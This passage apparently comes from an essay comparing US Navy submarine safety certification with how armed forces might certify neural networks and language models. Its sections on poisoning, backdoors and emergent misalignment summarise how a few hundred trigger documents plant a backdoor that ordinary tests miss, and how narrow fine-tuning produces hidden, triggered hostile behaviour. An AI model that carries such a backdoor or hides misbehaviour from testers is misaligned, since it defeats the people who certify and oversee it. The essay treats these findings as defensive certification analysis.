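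The Navy also surveyed how the aviation industry certifies fly-by-wire control systems, and in 2004 it issued a separate manual for those on submarines. Schaffer (2015), in *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, says the programme aims for maximum reasonable assurance that the control system will not cause an accident or prevent the boat from recovering after a flood or a jammed control surface. The programme covers the electronics and software that handle safety-critical functions and data.

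The manual is not public, but contracts show some of its effects. In *66--TRANSDUCER,PRESSURE*, a 2025 solicitation for a pressure sensor, the Navy requires inspection of every unit, not just a sample, and refuses certificates that contain phrases such as "to the best of our knowledge". A neural network supplier could truthfully sign an equally unqualified statement about the file and its test results, but not about how the network would behave at sea.

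The software in this programme appears to be written rather than learned. According to NASA, the shipbuilder Electric Boat divides the ship's specification into component specifications, then writes performance requirements for the components' software. Suppliers provide hazard analyses. Colleagues review each software product with safety staff present, and engineers use fault trees and similar methods to examine the requirements, the design and any later changes. For the Virginia's control system, Navy laboratories also check the critical software independently. Certification begins after the programmers have finished the code and unit-tested it.

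Many conventional safeguards would work for a network. Engineers can analyse the hazards of a learned controller, review its training program and ask a laboratory to repeat its tests. But unit testing would not work. In ordinary software, a unit is a small piece of code that a programmer wrote to do a specific job, such as converting a gauge reading into a depth, and the test checks whether it does that job. Nobody specifies what a single unit in a neural network should do, so a tester has nothing to compare its output with.

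The Navy could still let a network recommend angles for the diving planes if conventional software kept the angles within safe limits and the crew could disconnect the network. It could then certify that software and the disconnect switch much as it does now. The limits would have to depend on speed and depth, because an angle that is harmless near the surface can quickly take a fast submarine below its safe depth. The crew would have to notice a problem in time to disconnect the network. According to Schaffer, one of the programme's recent lessons is that a computer's behaviour drives the human response. A crew that had received good recommendations for months might be slow to reject a bad one.

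## Tracing materials and controlling later changes

The Navy certifies a submarine as a particular set of parts in a particular condition. Over the boat's decades of service, workers repair or replace many of those parts. To keep the certificate valid, the Navy has to know where each part inside the certification boundary came from and what anyone has done to it since.

### One valve, from contract to signed record

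Sullivan told Congress that material control runs from the purchase contract through receipt inspection, storage and handling to installation. For a valve on a cooling-water pipe, the contract names the alloy and the tests the supplier must run. The foundry melts a batch of metal, pours several valve bodies from it, and tests sample pieces for composition and strength. Each body carries a mark that links it to its batch.

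When the valve arrives, an inspector checks the mark against the supplier's papers. The storekeeper tags the valve and keeps it apart from ordinary stock, because valves made of different alloys can look the same. A worker installs it by a written procedure and records which valve went where. After the pressure test, the people responsible sign the record, which the Navy keeps for as long as the boat is in service.

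This paperwork is useful because metal is fairly predictable. An alloy's composition and heat treatment largely determine its strength and toughness. The metal in a batch was mixed in one furnace, so engineers can learn a good deal about every valve body from that batch by testing a sample piece. The sample can't show whether a particular body has a bubble in it, so the yard also needs the X-ray and the pressure test.

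The records also let the Navy find bad parts later. Suppose a foundry poured 60 valve bodies from one batch, and metallurgists discover a year later that the metal is too brittle. The records might show eight in a warehouse and 52 on nine boats, each in a known position. Workers can then replace the 52 valves and leave the rest of each boat as it was. As part of its certification process, Electric Boat ties every known problem to the specific hulls affected.

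Keeping such records for decades is hard even for the Navy. In 2025 its auditors found that the office in charge of attack submarines was not properly retaining serialised records. According to the DoD Inspector General, the office still had not finished correcting this by April 2026.

### When the record is false

A complete record can still contain false results. Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of cast high-strength steel for submarines. According to the Justice Department, its Tacoma foundry spent 30 years producing castings, many of which had failed laboratory tests. The foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, hid the failures by falsifying results for more than 240 productions of steel. Gene Johnson of the Associated Press reported that Bradken paid $10.9 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and that the government did not disclose which submarines were affected.

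Tracing didn't prevent this fraud, because well-kept records can still contain false test results, but it helped afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) instructed the department's sites to locate, evaluate and report any components they might have bought from Bradken. A site could do that only if it knew who had made its parts. To catch such a fraud earlier, someone independent of the foundry would have had to retest some of the metal.

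### Papers for a neural network

The raw materials of a network are its training examples, the program that fits the weights, and often an older network that somebody else trained. Developers can keep records of all of these.

A dataset record for the vessel classifier would state who took each photograph, where and with which camera, and who labelled it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed a standard set of questions for such records, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product, with version numbers. SPDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has had sections for AI models and datasets since 2024.

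Developers can also sign the file of weights by combining its hash with a secret number. Anyone with the matching public number can then check that the holder of the secret number signed exactly this file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025.

| Record | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset record | Where the examples came from and who labelled them | Whether the record is true and complete |
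| Bill of materials | Which components the developer claims to have used | Whether the developer used anything else |
| Signature on the weights | Who signed this exact file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the file was sound when they signed it |

A navy could have all three records in order and still not know how the classifier labels a trawler in fog. If someone had tampered with the photographs before training, the developer would unknowingly sign weights trained on them, and the signature would still pass every check.

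Developers can reproduce a network down to the last digit if they use the same photographs in the same order, the same program and the same random starting weights, and set up identical hardware carefully. No foundry can reproduce a valve casting that exactly. But nobody can predict a network's mistakes from a list of its photographs, whereas metallurgists can predict a casting's strength from its composition and treatment.

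This exactness allows a check that foundries don't have. A Navy laboratory could retrain the classifier from the recorded ingredients and compare the hashes. A match would be strong evidence that the dataset record and the bill of materials are true, which a signature can't provide. The check is realistic for a small classifier but would be far too expensive for a large language model.

### Taking out a bad batch

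Suppose the Navy learns that a contractor labelled 2,000 photographs of patrol craft as trawlers. Finding every boat that carries the network trained on those photographs is easier than finding 52 valves, because a computer can compare hashes across the whole fleet in minutes. Removing their effect from the network is the difficult part.

Training moves each weight in small steps, and every step depends on where the previous ones left it. For example, suppose a weight starts at 0. A bad batch of photographs pulls it towards 10 and a good batch pulls it towards 2, and each batch moves it half the remaining distance. If the bad batch comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 5, and the good batch then brings it back to 3.5. A developer who kept a log might try to undo the bad batch by subtracting the 5 it added, but that gives −1.5, whereas training on the good batch alone would have given 1.

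In a real network, the bad photographs shift millions of weights, and all later training starts from the shifted values. The only fully reliable remedy is to train again without those photographs. Retraining the classifier might take a few days of computing, and the Navy would then have a new network to test. The developer of a large language model may have spent tens of millions of dollars on training and is unlikely to repeat it for one customer.

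*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that requires less retraining. Developers divide the examples into separate groups, train one network on each, and combine the networks' outputs by majority vote. To remove an example, they retrain only the network that used it. If the Navy put each contractor's photographs in a separate group, it could withdraw one contractor's work much as it withdraws a batch of steel. However, each network would learn from fewer photographs, which usually makes it less accurate, and one contractor's photographs may show only one coast.

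Other methods adjust the finished network until it seems to have lost whatever it learned from the unwanted data, but they are harder to trust. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested a leading method for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. They recovered most of the knowledge by training the model further on ten unrelated examples.

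### Finding the examples responsible

Developers need to know which training examples caused a problem before they remove any. When a metal part cracks, the mark on it identifies the batch it came from. A wrong label produced by a model can't be traced this way, because every photograph in the training set may have contributed to it.

Koh and Liang adapted a statistical method to this problem in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a network trained on *n* examples, they estimate how removing one example *z* would change the error on a test photograph:

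change in error ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Each ∇*L* is a list of slopes, one per weight, that together give the direction in which that photograph's error increases fastest. *H* is a table of how the slopes of the training error change as the weights change. If the result is positive, removing *z* would increase the error, so *z* had been helping. If the result is negative, *z* may have contributed to the error.

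*H* has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 10 million weights, that is 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, so a model's output may not trace back to any single passage. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) and found that the estimates were often inaccurate for deeper networks.

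Influence estimates are still useful as leads. If the classifier labels a ferry as a warship, engineers could rank the training photographs by estimated influence and check the top hundred for wrong labels, which saves them from looking at every photograph. They could then retrain without the mislabeled ones and see whether the mistake disappears. Only the retraining result would be evidence that those photographs caused the mistake.

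### How little bad data an attacker needs

In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad data to teach a network something its developers don't want. One aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in its input.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each document contained up to 1,000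 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

The team tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each fragment of text was as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

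The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a 13-billion-weight model.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected how many poisoned ones they needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its general abilities were about the same, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

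These results don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a military planning model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model choose a bad route whenever a certain unit appears might need many more examples. Commercial developers also train much larger models than these, then train them further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this further training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened with more training on clean text. The researchers also put the documents in the training set themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

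The experiment does show that an inspector is unlikely to find poisoned documents by sampling the training data. The largest models were trained on 260 billion fragments of text, or 260 million documents if each has about 1,000 fragments. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a one in 100 chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Sampling worked on Thresher's pipe joints because about one in seven of the tested joints was bad.

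The planted documents are much easier to find once somebody discovers the trigger. A developer who has kept the training text can search all of it for that phrase and see which websites supplied the documents containing it. Without the text, the developer can't find out what else came from the same source. As with Bradken's steel, the record is mostly useful after someone has found the problem.

### Buying a model without its papers

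An armed force that buys a commercial language model may never see the model's training records. Companies often treat their training data as a trade secret, and copyright disputes give them another reason to say little about it. A customer with a large budget can ask for more than the supplier tells the public, but the supplier may refuse. The supplier may also lack complete answers if it scraped text from millions of websites or trained the model on the output of an older one.

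The headquarters could still insist on signed weights and a fixed version, which would be little burden to the supplier. It could also ask the supplier to deposit its training records with a trusted third party, who would open them only if something went wrong. Investigators would then have records to search, and the supplier could keep its secrets until that happened.

If the supplier agrees to none of this, the model is like a casting without papers. The headquarters should use it only where its mistakes will not matter much or someone will catch them.

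### Opening up a certified system

Re-entry control begins when someone wants to work on a part inside the certification boundary. Sullivan called it the backbone of keeping a boat certified. The paperwork identifies the work and the standards it must meet. The people who authorise the work, do it, and certify it and its tests must all sign. The process is meant to return every part to a fully certified condition and leave a record that an auditor can follow.

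The Inspector General's team examined one such record, for a torpedo tube repair on USS New Hampshire in 2024. An inspector and the boat's quality assurance officer had both signed off on the finished work. These forms describe the work and testing and list the reference documents and materials used. According to a summary of changes to the fleet's maintenance manual, which NAVSEA publishes, crews must also manage work on the edge of the boundary as SUBSAFE work.

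Re-entry control saves effort because engineers usually know how far the effects of a repair extend. After replacing a valve, the yard pressure-tests the valve, its joints and the pipe, but doesn't need to retest unrelated equipment such as the periscope.

### What counts as re-entry for a model?

A model has no bolts to undo, so a headquarters would have to decide which changes make its old tests unreliable:

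| Change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| New weights | Any answer may be different |
| Fine-tuning for one task | Answers on other tasks may change too |
| New standing instructions | The model reads them before every request |
| New tool, such as permission to edit files | An error in a sentence can become an action |
| New data feed | The same question may get a different answer |

All five should count as re-entry, but not every update to a data feed should. Engineers survey bridges regularly, and entering a new load limit in the database is ordinary use. A change of units should count, because it can make the system dangerous even when no one has changed the model. Suppose the database switches from tonnes to short tons, but the model still reads the numbers as tonnes. A limit of 40 short tons is about 36 tonnes, so the model would send a 39-tonne vehicle over a bridge that can't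 carry it.

New weights can introduce errors even when they improve overall accuracy. Suppose version 12 of the vessel classifier labels 9,700 of 10,000 photographs correctly and version 13 labels 9,800 correctly. Version 13 still gets 200 wrong, and all 200 could be photographs that version 12 got right. If many of them show the ferry that crosses the boat's usual patrol area, version 13 is worse for this boat despite its higher score. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions' results on each photograph as well as their total scores.

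### When a small change spreads

A yard that replaces a valve retests only the valve, but experiments since 2025 show that it is unsafe for a developer who fine-tunes a model for one task to retest only that task.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some in favour of AI enslaving humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers.

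The insecure code alone does not explain the change, because the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The researchers suspect that the model learned something general from the apparent bad intent of an assistant that hides flaws. In another variant, they arranged the examples so that the hostile answers appeared only when the question contained a trigger. A retest without the trigger would have missed the change.

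Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a partial remedy in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour on their tests. They also found internal patterns of activity associated with the bad behaviour, which inspectors might one day use to detect it.

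All these experiments used examples of bad conduct, so a headquarters that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand honest supply plans probably won't make it hostile. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. The headquarters should therefore repeat all its tests after any fine-tuning, including those for tasks it didn't mean to change.

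### Inspecting something that doesn't rust

Parts of a submarine deteriorate even if nobody works on them. The Navy therefore schedules inspections and tests under the Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Card programme to check that use, age and the environment have not degraded critical equipment too far. The crew can do some of these inspections, while others need a shipyard. NAVSEA tracks whether each one happens on time, and the results are the technical basis for letting the boat keep operating without restriction.

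A model's weights don't corrode, but the evidence that a ship classifier works can still go out of date as fishermen buy new boats, navies repaint old ones and salt scratches the camera lens. This change in the inputs is called distribution shift. Repeating the original test won't reveal it because the test uses the same photographs each time, so periodic inspections need new ones.

Suppose the classifier had an error rate of 3 per cent when the Navy certified it. Every three months, people check its labels for 300 new encounters, about two days' worth for one boat. If the error rate is still 3 per cent, they should find about nine errors, and they would find 18 or more in only about one inspection in 200. The Navy might therefore withdraw the certificate and investigate if they find 18 or more. If the error rate has risen to 8 per cent, an inspection will detect the rise about nine times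 in ten under this rule.

Someone has to establish what the 300 vessels really were. In peacetime this is often possible because many ships broadcast their identity by radio. In war, when the Navy most needs the inspection, it will be least reliable because the ships that matter most will switch off their transmitters or broadcast a false name.

### A new model every month

SUBSAFE keeps a certificate valid by changing as little as possible at a time. Most of the evidence for a 20-year-old boat still applies after a repair because most of the boat is the same. Replacing a language model changes all its weights at once, so the old test results describe a model no longer in use.

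The Pentagon wants to replace models quickly. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the department's AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He also writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

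It can be reasonable to replace a certified model quickly. A newer model may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks that fool the old one, and a supplier may stop supporting the version that a headquarters has certified. The Navy, too, would replace a valve with a better one despite tedious paperwork.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military AI should meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems, and that lowering those thresholds to adopt it faster may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The argument is persuasive for a system that can kill people or lose a convoy, but it matters less for a program that drafts memos, where a bad version wastes some time.

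Thirty days can be enough for serious testing if the headquarters has prepared. Suppose it keeps 500 supply problems ready and an experienced officer needs half an hour to grade the model's plan for each one. Grading them all would take 250 hours, or about a week for six officers. The headquarters could also give the new model copies of real requests while the old one continues to do the work, and compare their answers. Thirty days is too short to show how a model performs over a year of changing seasons and staff, and nobody will ever have that evidence if the headquarters replaces the model every few months.

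### Approving changes in advance

A navy can avoid repeating the entire certification for every small change by deciding beforehand which changes are acceptable and how to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests for each one and the possible effects on patients. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

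For the vessel classifier, the plan might allow the engineers to retrain the network with more photographs of the same 40 vessel types from the same model of camera. They could not change the training program or the arrangement of the layers. Before any boat used the new version, a separate team would test it on 3,000 fresh encounters. The plan would set a maximum error rate overall and another for each important condition, such as small craft at dusk, so that improvement in easy conditions couldn't hide additional errors in hard ones. Any other change, such as a new camera, a 41st vessel type or permission to pass closer to fishing vessels, would require full certification.

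Such a plan should also require engineers to compare every version with the one the Navy originally certified. If they compared each version only with the previous one, and the plan allowed accuracy to drop by half a percentage point each time, ten updates could lower it by five points without breaking the limit.

They should also record every failed attempt. Suppose a version that is not good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

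1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

A reviewer who sees only the successful test would have no way of knowing this.

The same approach would allow far fewer changes to the planning model. The headquarters could give advance approval for new bridge surveys that keep the same units and format, and perhaps for small changes to the layout of the route form. New weights from the supplier would always need the full set of tests, because nobody can say in advance how far their effects will spread.

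Going back to the last certified version is an emergency change that is safe to approve beforehand for both systems. For this to work, the Navy has to keep the old weights, the software around them and a computer that can still run them. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract has to bar the supplier from deleting the old version. The data feeds also have to stay in a format that the old version can read.

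## Design review and technical authority

Even with a plan for approving changes, somebody has to decide whether to accept a part, or a new version of a network, that falls slightly short of its requirement. A programme manager has a budget and a delivery date to meet, so he has good reasons to accept it. In the US Navy, he can request a departure from the requirement but cannot grant it.

### Three offices and a named engineer

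In 2003, three offices at NAVSEA headquarters shared the work of SUBSAFE, and Sullivan called each organisationally independent. Programme managers ran construction and repair, including cost and schedule. The technical authority set the technical requirements and ruled on departures from them. The safety and quality assurance office managed SUBSAFE and audited the organisations that did the work.

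Suppose a yard receives a valve whose wall is 2 millimetres thinner than the drawing requires, and a replacement would take four months. The programme manager may want to keep the valve, but an engineer from the technical authority has to judge whether it is strong enough. Under a NAVSEA instruction that NASA quotes, programme managers choose among alternatives that the technical authority has already found acceptable. The manager can therefore consider the schedule when choosing between acceptable valves, but cannot keep the thin valve to save time unless the engineer finds it strong enough.

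The Navy gives this authority to named people. An engineer receives a warrant for a defined technical field, sets the standards in that field and answers personally for the decisions. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019) describes this system at private shipyards, where Navy offices supervise the contracts. Each office has a chief engineer with a warrant, who can approve minor departures from requirements and sends major ones to headquarters.

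The same engineers take part in design review. A ship design manager is accountable for the whole design, and the shipyard office reviews every drawing that needs government approval and audits those that don't. In SUBSAFE's own design review, engineers check that the specifications and drawings include the programme's requirements. Before anyone cuts metal, engineers who have watched earlier boats being built can object to a joint that no inspector could reach.

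The three offices were only partly separate. In 2003 the safety office and the managers of major overhauls belonged to the same directorate, whose head certified boats after overhaul. A shipyard's chief engineer likewise reports to both the office that runs the contract and the Navy's chief engineer. The clearest separation was at the top, where a different directorate had final authority over technical requirements. Sullivan ran that directorate, so he was describing his own office.

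Independence is also of little use to an engineer who doesn't understand the subject. Sullivan told Congress that NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that he worried about its ability to keep giving adequate technical support. An armed force appointing a warrant holder for neural networks would need someone able to tell a supplier that its test was badly designed, and the supplier could probably pay that person much more.

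### When small departures add up

SUBSAFE treats waivers as exceptions, but several departures from specification that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. NAVSEA therefore requires engineers to review all of a ship's temporary departures as a group before events such as sea trials. The review leaves out permanent departures because the technical authority has already accepted them for the life of the ship.

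Suppose the unmanned boat's vessel classifier has three departures. The engineers tested few small craft at dusk, a second supplier made some of the cameras, and the radio link to the operator ashore is slow in the evening. A warrant holder might reasonably accept each one on its own. Together they mean that the classifier may mislabel a small craft seen at dusk through one of the second supplier's cameras, when the operator is least able to correct it.

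For a network, the aggregate review should also include the permanent departures. Engineers can often tell whether a thin valve and a misplaced bracket affect each other, but they can't calculate how an untested camera will affect a network's labels at dusk.

### Naval Reactors under one admiral

Naval Reactors puts programme management, technical requirements and safety under the same person. In 2003 its director was a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest in the US military. About 25 section heads at headquarters reported directly to him. One section specialised in reactor safety, but NASA found that it had no special veto. Every engineer was responsible for safety. Naval Reactors ran its own programme management to keep budgets and schedules from affecting safety.

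Everyone could easily have ended up agreeing with the admiral, but the procedure for technical decisions made that harder. One of two laboratories would write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what answer it wanted. The recommendation had to record any dissenting opinion and explain why the laboratory had not followed it.

An engineer at headquarters then wrote the reply and sent it to colleagues in every affected field. Each had to be satisfied with the action both in his own field and overall. The admiral received a pink copy as soon as the engineer had written the reply, and could put it on hold. If the engineers still disagreed after their section heads had tried to settle the matter, those who objected wrote a dissent, which the admiral considered together with the proposal.

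Other arrangements supported this. The director interviewed every engineer who applied to headquarters. The main contractors received a fixed fee with no bonuses, so finishing early earned them nothing extra. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing differing opinions.

The method depends heavily on the director and on a staff who stay long enough to deal with the consequences of their decisions. An armed force could adopt the letters and written dissents within a month, but building a comparable staff would take decades. The method also gets little outside scrutiny. According to NASA, external review of reactor safety was limited to the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee, which examined new designs.

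### What NASA and the Columbia board took from the Navy

NASA began comparing its methods with the Navy's in August 2002. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch.

The comparison found that the Navy and NASA meant fundamentally different things by a requirement. The Navy tried to write requirements that engineers could meet, and then enforced them. NASA set what its own team called "requirement goals", knowing that many designs would miss them, and the programme manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. This can work if people examine every waiver thoroughly. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items, those whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, had waivers. More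 than a third of those waivers had gone at least ten years without a review.

NASA outlined three ways to make a safety decision. At a "long table" the project manager decides, and others can only advise or appeal to someone higher up, which was roughly how the shuttle programme worked. At a "round table" anyone can refuse to agree and refer the decision to someone higher up. In a "triangle" the project manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official must all agree. The team warned that every extra veto makes the project manager less accountable, because responsibility moves up to whoever settles the disagreements.

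The Columbia board recommended an independent body similar to the Navy's separate technical authority. This body would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

The board also praised Naval Reactors, even though that programme does not separate technical authority from the schedule. In both Navy programmes, an engineer who objects can take the objection to someone with the power to act on it, and the programme has to show that the part is safe. The board found that this burden of proof was reversed during Columbia's last flight, when engineers worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe and their managers turned down the satellite pictures that might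 have proved it.

### Reviewing a design that nobody wrote

Engineers can check almost everything that determines a valve's strength from its drawing. A review panel can't read a network's weights this way, but people made many of the decisions around the weights, and the panel can review those decisions as usual.

Suppose a panel reviews the vessel classifier before anyone trains the final version. The boat alerts an operator ashore when it sees a warship and ignores fishing vessels. The panel starts with the intended use and notices that a warship labelled as a trawler will produce no alert, so no one will look at the picture. This is the most serious labelling error in the hazard analysis, and the requirement must limit its rate separately from the overall error rate.

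The panel then checks the architecture, meaning how the software is put together. The camera has a 60-degree lens, so at 3 kilometres its view is

2 × 3,000 × tan 30° ≈ 3,460 metres

wide. The software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels across, which makes each pixel about 15 metres wide. A 20-metre trawler would be little more than one pixel long. No amount of training could teach a network to recognise a trawler from that, and the panel has found the problem without looking at a single weight. With a 10-degree lens that turns towards each vessel, and with the original 640 pixels, the trawler would be about 24 pixels long.

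Most of the fishing vessels in the training photographs are in harbour. The panel can't tell whether the network will rely on the harbour to recognise them, but it can require photographs of fishing vessels at sea and a separate score on those photographs before the next review.

As a fallback, the engineers propose that the boat alert the operator whenever the network's score is low, which they expect to happen for one vessel in five. A boat that meets a vessel every ten minutes would then send about 29 alerts a day. When the panel asks about the human role, it learns that one operator will watch 50 boats. That operator would get an alert every minute, day and night, so the navy would need more operators, fewer boats or a better classifier.

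The panel should refuse approval at this point, if only because of the lens and the staffing. A second review after training would have to rely much more on tests, because sensible decisions can still produce a network that labels ferries as warships. Design review and testing are two checks on the same drawing when the part is a valve, but reviewing a network's design mostly determines whether the tests will be worth running.

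### Rules that armed forces already have

The US Department of Defense has required senior review of some autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve weapons subject to this review before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before the armed forces field them.

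The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and new testing if the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including certain human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles.

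Neither the vessel classifier nor the planning model would need this review as described so far. The planning model is not a weapon system. If the boat carried a missile and an operator ashore chose each target after reading the classifier's label, the directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review. The exemption makes sense if the operator examines the picture, but an operator with a minute for each alert may just accept the label. The classifier would then in effect choose the target, even though the operator is recorded as choosing it.

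The British rules cover more kinds of system. *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including software unconnected to weapons. It covers systems from planning to disposal. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety. More serious risks need approval from more senior people. Because *JSP 936* is ministry policy and not an act of Parliament, the ministry can depart from it, but the policy can't override the law.

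Both documents say who must approve a system, but they leave much of the technical standard to others. Three senior officials can't check fine technical details themselves, so they depend on engineers to tell them what could go wrong. SUBSAFE's warrant holders would be a useful example for those engineers. The usual American practice under MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety, gives the programme side more power. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks, and more senior acquisition officials accept the higher ones.

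### The safety case

A review panel needs a document to judge, and in Britain this is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case presented in one common type of diagram.

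*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of trustworthy facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers are often tempted to omit it because the connection seems obvious to them.

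One claim about the vessel classifier might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a warship passes within 3 kilometres in daylight off this coast, the boat fails to alert the operator less than 5 per cent of the time |
| Evidence | In 300 test passes by warships, the boat failed to send an alert six times |
| Argument | The passes were like those the boat will meet in service, and six failures in 300 would be very unlikely if the true rate were 5 per cent or more |

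Six failures in 300 is 2 per cent. If the passes were independent, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 4 per cent, so the claim seems safe.

A reviewer then asks which warships took part, and learns that the navy used 12 of its own ships, each of which passed the boat 25 times. With a correlation of 0.2 between the errors on one ship, the formula for repeated photographs of the same vessel gives a divisor of

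1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8.

The 300 passes are equivalent to about 52 independent passes, with about one failure. The engineers can now be confident only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent, so the argument for their claim fails even though all the evidence was true.

The reviewer's question also shows how to repair the case. If 60 ships made five passes each and the boat again failed six times, the 300 passes would count as about 167 independent passes, and the bound would be just under 5 per cent. The reviewer would still want to know why a test with friendly ships is evidence about enemy ships.

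### Arguing for the answer you want

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objects that asking people to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a boat is safe will look for successful tests. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does.

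In September 2006, a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The contractor handed over the work as finished with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open.

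Supporters of safety cases reply that a good one must include defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false or the argument might not hold. "Only 12 ships took part" is a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Engineers record each doubt, then answer it, change the system or admit that the doubt remains. Khlaaf and Myers West say that defeaters dealt with the criticism about confirmation bias long ago.

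Relying on defeaters alone to answer Leveson's objection seems too optimistic. They give reviewers a place to record doubts but don't ensure that anyone looks for them. A team that believes in its classifier can list ten weak objections and answer them all. Defeaters work much better if people outside the programme write them, have enough time and receive credit for the ones that succeed. A warrant holder could also refuse to sign until the team had answered each one in writing, much as Naval Reactors required for dissents. Under those conditions the safety case answers most of Leveson's objection, because some of the people working on it are trying to show that the system is unsafe.

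### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

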